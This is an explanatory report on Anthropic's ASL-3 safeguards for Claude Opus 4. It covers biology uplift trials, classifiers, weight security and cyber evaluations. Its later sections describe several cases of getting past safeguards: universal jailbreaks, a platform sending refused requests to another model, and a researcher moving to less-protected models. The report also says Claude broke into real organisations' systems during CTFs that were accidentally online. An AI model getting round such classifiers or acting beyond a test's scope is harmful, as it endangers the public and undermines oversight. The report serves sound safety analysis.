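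The Frontier Red Team could still influence the outcome. It chose and ran many of the tests, and under the policy a capability report should include recommendations about deployment. But neither the report nor the criticism of it is public in full. Ho and Berg said that one could call the exact process for activating ASL-3 "rather opaque". Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether the reviewers agreed that Sonnet 4 could stay under ASL-2.

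Ho and Berg also questioned whether a company should be trusted to test its own products. A worrying result can bring delays and extra costs, which gives a developer a reason to test or report too little. Anthropic chose the more expensive option for Opus 4, so this objection weakens confidence in the clearance of Sonnet 4 more than in the decision to protect Opus 4. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. Government testers in the US and the UK examined Opus 4 before its release, and Anthropic said they would receive a lightly redacted copy of the capability report.

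### What ASL-3 changed for users

ASL-3 has one set of measures against misuse and another against theft. The measures against misuse focus on long conversations because Anthropic's experts thought AI would contribute most to a weapon by helping repeatedly over a long period. The company was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which would let an attacker get past the safeguards again and again. It wasn't trying to block every isolated fact that anyone can look up.

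The main safeguard is a pair of language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, that check what users send and what Claude writes back. They monitor a conversation as it happens and can stop Claude from giving a harmful answer. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted requests into prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but were relevant to weapons. It then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each.

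The threshold covers all CBRN weapons, but the classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones. Anthropic said it was considering whether to extend them.

In a test of simple harmful requests across many subjects, Opus 4 gave a harmless answer 98.43% of the time without the new safeguards and 98.76% with them. The safeguards blocked all the harmful biology answers when Anthropic ran those requests again. But these were single requests, so the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks, was a harder test. Anthropic ran an early round with the security company HackerOne, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet behind the new classifiers. That round and other testing uncovered a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had found fixes for them.

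Other measures are meant to catch what the classifiers miss. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards, which allows more careful analysis but is too late to stop an answer. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can use a language model to produce many similar attacks and train a classifier to recognise them. It aims to strengthen its defences within days or weeks, depending on how severe the jailbreak is.

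The classifiers sometimes block legitimate biology work, so Anthropic allows exemptions for organisations that it has vetted for legitimacy, basic security and past compliance with its rules. It continues to monitor them and can turn the classifiers back on. Exemptions reduce the problem for established laboratories, but a researcher without one may still be refused by mistake.

### Protecting the model from theft

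Anyone who stole Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls under ASL-3. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Company devices run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review.

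Anthropic considered its limits on outbound data more unusual. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so a low limit makes them slow to copy. If, to use invented numbers, a model filled one terabyte and an attacker could move only one megabyte per second out of the system, copying it would take more than 11 days, during which the security staff might notice. Anthropic described the first version of these limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

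Anthropic had estimated in its policy that this level of security would need 5–10% of the company's employees. It reported 5.2%, just above the bottom of that range, and counted people in "security-adjacent" roles.

Anthropic also narrowed the standard eight days before the release. According to the policy's version history on Anthropic's website, a revision on 14 May excluded "sophisticated insiders" and insiders compromised by a state from the thieves the standard had to guard against. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the model weights or can request temporary access.

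Anthropic called this a minor revision. A commenter on Lovely's article considered it a quiet weakening of the security requirements, and Lovely agreed that it was a more significant retreat than the change to the ASL-4 promise. The criticism has merit because the excluded employees have the easiest access to the weights, though requiring a second person's approval still gives some protection against them. After the change, Anthropic no longer had to show that it met the earlier requirement, although there is no public evidence that it would have failed to.

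### Was the precaution justified?

About three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI companies. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models already scored near the maximum on most of the public question sets, the companies gave too little detail about their private tests for the results to be interpreted, and both kinds of test largely left out the physical obstacles to making a weapon. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the danger remained plausible given the test results.

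They accepted that some secrecy was necessary, since a detailed rubric might help an attacker, but they didn't think this explained every omission. Publishing the range of possible scores, for example, would probably not help an attacker. They also thought Anthropic was mistaken to call the virology test saturated when the best score by any model was 43.8%. Part of that dispute is over the word "saturated", which Anthropic used to mean only that the test could no longer rule out danger.

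Anthropic disclosed more about its biology testing than the other companies did. Ho and Berg counted ten kinds of biology test for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. These gaps in disclosure also limit what anyone can conclude about the wider danger. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how novices would do with it in a planning trial like Anthropic's.

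The case for the precaution is strong if the protections are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. When Anthropic (2026) explained the third version of its policy, it said that putting ASL-3 in place had been a reasonable burden on its operations. Even a modest chance that Opus 4 could help someone cause a pandemic would justify that burden. The unpublished rubric and the uncertain uplift figure make it harder to show either that Opus 4 was dangerous or that it was safe. Under the policy, doubt about its safety was enough to require ASL-3.

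Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a final decision on whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. In August 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.1 under ASL-3, again "as a precautionary measure". It considered the upgrade too small to require a full assessment, so it ran only automated tests, without a new planning trial or a new session with outside experts. Those tests gave results similar to Opus 4's and couldn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

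By February 2026, Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory study to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

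Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It could protect Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had reached the threshold, but it acknowledged that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

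## Do written biology tests predict what people can do in a laboratory?

Making a biological weapon is physical work, and none of the tests behind the ASL-3 decision involved any. A novice in the planning trial could earn marks for writing down the right step without being able to carry it out.

Sceptics think most of the difficulty is in carrying out the laboratory work. As Ho and Berg describe the sceptics' case, this work takes hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Experiments also fail, so whoever runs them has to work out what went wrong and try again. The virologist Michael Imperiale warned in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. If a novice couldn't get past one stage, advice on the others would be useless.

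Ho and Berg thought the sceptics had a point but might be overstating it. Expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

### Hand skill and unwritten know-how

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "tacit knowledge", which covers two kinds of knowledge. The first is skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising the subtle visual signs that a reaction is ready. The second is know-how that someone could easily write down but that the protocol leaves out. A baker has the first kind if she can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, and the second if she knows that her oven runs 20 degrees hot.

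A chatbot can supply know-how that is rarely written down if somebody has mentioned it in the training data. It can help much less with manual skill, although a user can send it a photograph and ask what looks wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test often draws on unwritten know-how, so the high scores on it are some evidence that models have this knowledge, but they are not evidence about a novice's manual skill.

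Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. That is a fair reading for basic protocols, but the pilot was a very weak test of uplift, because Claude has little room to help when people succeed without it.

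### A trial with 153 novices

In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, almost certainly reports that study. The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial, and the paper's acknowledgments list four Anthropic employees who helped with design and operations. But the paper doesn't name Anthropic as a direct funder, and neither side appears to have explicitly confirmed the link. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

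Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, with 76 people, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with no safety classifiers running. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being assigned to a group.

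The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them only safety. They had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks used low-risk materials but drew on the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. The table combines the paper's result on that measure with the rates for single tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance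 novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, at 80% against 63%. This suggests the models may have helped, but the comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for having tested several tasks.

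People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so one early lead can be counted many times.

### What four completions and five completions can rule out

The trial was large for a laboratory study but too small to detect differences reliably at a success rate of 6%. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. It calculated that, at the much lower rate it found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in completions from 6.6% to about 12%. Two more completions in the model group would have put that group ahead.

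The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of completion by about three-quarters or more than doubling them, but it is evidence against very large effects. Fivefold uplift, Anthropic's threshold for significant added risk, would have meant about 25 completions in the model group, which had four.

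Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that the models helped at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the raw completion rates only by coincidence.) For the core sequence as a whole, they estimated an uplift of 1.32 times. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a result on the registered measure. It still provides the best single estimate available, which suggests that the models helped modestly.

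That is well below the 2.53 times that Anthropic measured for Opus 4 in its written planning trial. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a ratio of marks and the other a ratio of completion rates, and the laboratory group could choose among several companies' models. But the gap supports Anthropic's view that applying real-world limits to a written test is cautious.

The completion rates also suggest that a few able people accounted for most of the successes. In the internet group, 18% managed the cloning and 12% produced the virus. If these outcomes were independent, about 2% would have done both, yet 6.6% completed the whole core sequence. An attack needs only one capable person, so the average over all novices may not be the most important number. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models helped some kinds of people more than others, but they could check this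 only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the other tasks.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one project, so the trial didn't test the sceptics' point about equipment. But participants had only eight weeks, while Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold allowed up to a year. They also couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, and a determined attacker would probably be more persistent than a paid volunteer.

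### Did people lack skill, or did they get bad advice?

The cell culture results suggest that hand skill was not the main barrier for novices. Cell culture was expected to be one of the tasks that depend most on hand skill, since scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task where the models seemed to help most.

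Cloning went badly for a different reason. Much of it is desk work, such as analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right fragments, and the models often made mistakes in this work that a novice has little chance of spotting. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would quickly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

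In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. How long the trial's result stays useful depends on why the novices failed. A better chatbot would change little if they lacked manual skill, but it could remove the problem within a year if they failed because the chatbot recommended the wrong materials.

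Participants' habits also played a part. Four in ten of those with models never sent them a picture, although the models' ability to read images could have helped with failed experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some techniques are easier to learn by watching. But part of the loss occurs even on written tests, before any lab work. In a Scale AI study described by the Hindustan Times, novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half the 55–61% that the latest models scored on their own.

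AI agents also show a gap between written answers and practical results, which a lack of manual skill can't explain. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes an experiment in which agents ran a powerful kind of microscope. Agents that did well on questions about the subject weren't reliably competent at designing, running and analysing experiments.

Automation may also replace some of the manual skill required. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol on a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. Hong's participants also had o4-mini but still struggled with cloning. However, the robot did only one part of the job, and people would need access to one.

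### Why there is no answer yet for 2026 models

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the 2025 trial, explained the difficulty in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposed running such trials about every six months, separately from any release, and using the results to interpret quicker tests. Money may not be a major obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million.

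He also thought the result should somewhat lower people's estimates of the current risk. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, so they expected more success and more uplift than the trial found. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also thought that a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 result and each other's answers.

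Righetti still argued that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. On that view, the trial gives no reason to regret ASL-3. But the case for ASL-3 now depends more on caution about the next models than on evidence that Opus 4 made novices dangerous.

### What people have tried to do with Claude

Anthropic can also see some of what its users attempt. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentioned earlier, covers cyberattacks and the five biological cases. All five involved working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

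The blocked grant application was for work on the chikungunya virus, aimed at immune evasion and easier spread. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions. The platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research documents, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

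In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had kept under ASL-2. Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly "clerical", though Claude also helped with study design, which is more than clerical work. Anthropic based this judgement on reading the messages and had no comparison to show how the researcher would have done without Claude.

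The other three cases met less resistance. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus. Two more researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes, and one told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. The classifiers mostly allowed this because Anthropic built them to keep known weapons away from novices.

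The cases are good evidence that scientists linked to state programmes want Claude's help with dual-use biology enough to disguise where they are. But the disguise doesn't show why they want it, since a scientist in a blocked country has to get around the restrictions to use Claude for anything. The applications don't show why either, because a vaccine laboratory and a careful weapons programme could write the same one. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the researchers' names partly because it was unsure of their aims.

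The cases also do not show that anyone succeeded in making a weapon, or how common such use is. Anthropic chose them because they were unusual. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It took the cases as a sign that state-linked researchers were seeking out its models, but said they were not evidence of an imminent threat.

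Hong's trial can't show whether a chatbot helps experts, because a trained virologist doesn't need help to keep cells alive. Righetti wants laboratory trials with expert teams to begin soon, but he expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established protocol. The trials would also need closer oversight, because a team that succeeded might have made something dangerous.

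## How does it measure hacking ability?

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can do the work itself. Testers can give Claude a computer with the usual security tools, point it at a practice target, and see whether it breaks in. They don't need a laboratory or a group of novices. The hard part is making the practice target resemble what a real attacker would face.

The basic exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to obtain a hidden string of text, the "flag". Security students and professionals already used CTFs for training and competitions. Marking a CTF is also more reliable than marking a written weapons plan, because the solver either finds the flag or doesn't.

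### From single puzzles to whole networks

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted its CTFs by the skill they required. Web challenges involve flaws in websites, and cryptography challenges involve flaws in the methods that protect secret data. In "pwn" challenges, the solver takes control of a program on another computer. In reverse engineering challenges, the solver works out what a program does without its source code.

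Some of these challenges came from Cybench, a public set of 40 CTFs. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took its challenges from four recent competitions and rated each one by how long the fastest human team had needed to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, none of the eight models they tested solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

The next step up is a network challenge, in which the model has to explore several connected machines, find weaknesses, and use one machine to reach another. Cyber ranges are a level above that. They are simulated networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. Anthropic used three ranges of 25 to 50 machines each, developed with Carnegie Mellon University.

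Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs that tests Claude with Anthropic, moved in the same direction, describing CTF-style tests as "often unrealistic" in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. But realistic tests also carry risks. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during CTFs that were accidentally connected to the internet.

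### How hard is a challenge?

Anthropic rates the difficulty of hacking challenges with SOLVE, a score from 0 to 10 that Irregular devised. An expert who knows the solution judges how hard it is to read the code, find the weakness and exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. A formula combines the four judgements into a score close to the highest of them, so a challenge with simple code but a very difficult exploit still counts as hard.

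| SOLVE score | Label | Anthropic's time estimate for one person | Irregular's description of who can solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3.9 | Easy | Under 1.5 hours | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | 1.5–4 hours | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | Much more than 4 hours | An expert |
| 9.0–10 | Expert | Not given | Someone with top research skills |

Anthropic calls the times very rough. They also can't be compared with Cybench's times, which come from the fastest of many practised teams.

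Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* checked the score against 16 challenges from an Australian competition. SOLVE accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (on a logarithmic scale). That is a good result for a method that doesn't require holding a competition, although 16 challenges is a small sample.

Irregular acknowledged that experts may score the same challenge differently, and that a challenge that is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. The published version of its scoring system also didn't cover simulated network attacks, but Anthropic still labelled its network challenges easy or medium, so those labels have less support than the others. Irregular later extended the system to whole operations in *Introducing SOLVE+*.

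### What "solved within 30 attempts" means

Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if Claude found the flag in at least one of 30 attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would therefore get credit for the challenge about 79% of the time.

This overstates how much an attacker could rely on the model. A failed attempt on a defended network may set off an alarm, and the attacker may not get 29 more tries. Anthropic also pointed out that success after many attempts may not help novices, who need the model to do everything itself.

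The measure also hides differences between models, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would get credit for a challenge almost as often as one that succeeds 50% of the time. Success rates can vary widely between models. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that on one web challenge with several steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts and Opus 4 in well over half.

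Testing a model with 30 attempts can also understate the danger. A model with a 1% chance of success would fail all 30 about three-quarters of the time and get no credit, yet an attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) puts the cost of 30 attempts at one task at about $45, so 500 attempts would cost about $750. An attacker could also correct the model's mistakes along the way.

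The $45 figure comes from CyberGym, a test built on real open-source software. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for previously unknown flaws, it found them in 5% of projects with one attempt per project and in just over 33% with 30. If every project had the same 5% chance on each attempt, 30 attempts would have found flaws in about 79% of them, so repetition evidently helps a lot on some projects and very little on others.

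### Claude Opus 4's results

The table shows how many challenges Opus 4 solved within 30 attempts.

| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 12 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 22 |
| Pwn | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 |
| Network | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | None set | 2 of 4 |
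| All five | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 | 31 of 58 |

Opus 4 solved most of the easy challenges, a third of the medium ones and about a fifth of the hard ones. But in reverse engineering, it solved the only hard challenge and neither of the medium ones, which supports Irregular's warning that difficulty may differ for people and models.

Irregular reported the same 31 successes but out of 48 challenges, which gives a success rate of 65% instead of 53%. Neither company explained the difference. Sonnet 4 solved 25.

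Anthropic treated the network challenges and the ranges as its main indicators of catastrophic risk. It reported that a Claude model had, for the first time, solved a network challenge without assistance. (It repeated this claim in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, probably by carrying over old text.) There were only four network challenges, so one more success would have raised Opus 4's score from 50% to 75%.

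Anthropic disclosed the least about the ranges, which were the most realistic tests. It reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three, but gave no scores. Both models had extra attack software for these tests. Anthropic didn't test Sonnet 4 on the ranges, and the November system card had no range results.

Irregular's account of the failures is more informative than the totals. Both Claude 4 models often knew which tool to use but misread its output or gave it the wrong settings. They sometimes abandoned a good plan after a small setback. Sonnet 4 once searched a network for a server but skipped more than half of the possible addresses. Such mistakes matter more in a long attack, where one can undo all the earlier progress.

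### Why there was no cyber threshold

Anthropic wanted the tests to detect when Claude could help three kinds of attacker. Unskilled criminals might use it to carry out many more small attacks. Elite groups might use it to run several serious operations at once. Weak states might reach the level of the strongest state hackers, most likely because a model could find new vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them.

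All three concerns are about how much more people could do with Claude, but Anthropic's cyber suite contained no uplift trial. The tests measured what Claude could do by itself. The results are reasonable evidence about automated attacks, but weaker evidence about a skilled team that would use Claude for only part of an operation.

The Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 set capability thresholds for weapons but none for hacking. Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.5 system card that it was unsure whether a cyberattack could meet the policy's definition of a catastrophe. A single incident would have to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill thousands of people, and no past attack had done that.

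This definition fits badly with Anthropic's concern about unskilled criminals. Anthropic estimated that an average attack costs a large company between a few million and tens of millions of dollars to remedy. Ten thousand extra attacks at $10 million each would cost $100 billion, but the policy wouldn't cover that harm because no single attack would count as a catastrophe.

Anthropic concluded that the Claude 4 models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities" in hacking, but it hadn't set a score that would have led it to the opposite conclusion. As a result, no cyber score could require ASL-3 protections for Opus 4.

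When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the policy had no cyber threshold, but the company still added faster detection of cyber misuse and said it might block malicious traffic as it happened. It based this on its tests, its own red-teaming and evidence of real misuse. A threshold would have committed Anthropic to acting and let outsiders judge whether it had acted in time.

### How Claude used up Cybench

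The table follows Claude's scores on Cybench over two years.

| Model | Released | Attempts allowed | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model of early 2024 | Early 2024 | Probably 5 | About 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 | About a third |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 30 | 22 of 39 (56%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Autumn 2025 | 10 | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1 | 82% |
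| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 | 100% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed the number of attempts and left out a few challenges it had trouble running. In a fairer comparison, two models each had ten attempts on the same 37 challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9% and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, so the success rate doubled in little more than half a year.

Anthropic described Claude's earlier gains in hacking as a by-product of making the model generally more useful. But it deliberately trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and fix vulnerabilities as well. It avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware, though finding vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders.

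Memorised answers could explain some of the improvement, since people often publish solutions after a competition. In early 2025, Anthropic wrote new challenges to check for this and concluded that the progress was real. Zhang and colleagues had chosen recent challenges for Cybench partly to keep them out of the models' training data, but by 2026 those challenges were two to four years old, so the risk of memorisation had grown.

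Opus 4.6's perfect score covers 35 of the 40 challenges, according to *Section 3* of hugobowne's notes on a later system card. AI World reports that Anthropic had already declared Cybench saturated when it released that model. The benchmark had lasted about 18 months. Tests close to saturation can also hide differences among strong models, as Epoch AI found when it looked at comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

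Harder tests have to be new as well as realistic. For *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular built scenarios from scratch, with login pages, internal wikis and outdated systems that a model has to explore before it can find a way in.

### Claude against human teams

Competitions also provide new challenges, along with human scores for comparison. In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests meant mainly for people. Keane Lucas of the Frontier Red Team started the project, and the results surprised even his colleagues, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).

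| Competition | Type | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western regional college qualifier (February) | Defending a network | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF (March) | CTFs, mainly for high schools | 297th of 10,460; solved 32 of 41 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human (March) | CTFs | 30th of 161; solved 19 of 20 |
| Western regional college final (March) | Defending a network | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF (April) | Very hard CTFs | Solved none |
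| DEF CON qualifier (April) | Very hard CTFs | Solved none |
| Airbnb (June) | CTFs for technology companies | 39th of about 180; solved 15 of 30 |

Anthropic said that Claude often placed in the top quarter, though by its own figures Claude did so in three of the seven contests. The two contests in which Claude solved nothing are at least as informative, because they show the limits of its ability in spring 2025. At PlaidCTF, one of those two, about 70% of the teams also solved nothing.

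Claude solved easier problems quickly and then stalled. In the Airbnb contest, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days. In the HackTheBox contest, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house, and it then worked alone. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have placed 22nd if it had started on time. Claude was fast partly because several copies worked on different challenges at once, which a real attacker could also arrange.

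The defensive contests were less even. In the qualifier, the organisers attacked Claude's network less aggressively than the human teams' networks, and in the final, Claude didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. Claude also failed in ways a person probably wouldn't. For example, one server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in, and the text drawings of fish filled Claude's working memory until it forgot what it was doing.

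These placings soon went out of date. According to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, the gap between AI systems and the best human teams narrowed over the rest of 2025, and contest platforms began letting organisers restrict AI use.

### The same model with different tools

Claude's results also depended on its tools. At PicoCTF, its score rose most slowly while a researcher copied challenges into an ordinary chat window. It rose much faster once Claude could use Kali Linux, an operating system with security software built in. In the college qualifier, an outdated tool for entering commands held Claude back. Anthropic then improved the tool, and Claude handled the network in the final better.

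When Zhang and colleagues gave models web search or a more flexible way of entering commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on Cybench but GPT-4o did worse. So a test can favour one model even if it gives every model the same tools.

A study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found the largest effect when it compared models with and without an added software layer called Incalmo. Anthropic reported the first results in June 2025, from tests of six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Models using Incalmo fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. No model completed an attack without it, and the best result was one stolen file.

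*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) later expanded the test to 40 networks. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one important item, such as a sensitive database, on 37 of them with the layer, but on only 3 with the best alternative set-up. The successful attacks each took less than an hour and cost no more than $15. The layer also mattered more than model size, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model, succeeded on most of the networks with the layer.

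The networks were easier targets than most real ones, so the 37 successes don't mean that Sonnet 4 could have broken into 37 companies. Nobody was defending the networks, and the attacks used only known vulnerabilities. The researchers had also built some of the layer's tools with these scenarios in mind, so an attacker would need to add other tools to attack a real network.

The comparison still shows that a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability can be very misleading when testers don't bring out the model's full ability. A score measures the model and its tools together, so without the layer, Sonnet 4 seemed almost unable to attack a large network. Anthropic expected the layer to matter less over time, because better models would do more of the planning themselves.

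## What has Claude's hacking ability meant for real software and real attacks?

By early 2026 Claude could solve nearly all of the standard hacking exercises, so the Frontier Red Team turned to programs that people actually use. It asked Claude to look for zero-days, vulnerabilities that a program's maintainers don't yet know about. Claude can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published, and the maintainers can fix the flaws it finds.

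Claude Opus 4.6 produced the first large results. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in the browser in all of 2025. Claude had also found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software.

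An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something harmful, such as taking control of the computer. Opus 4.6 could rarely write one without help.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They attributed this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and said Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model for it.

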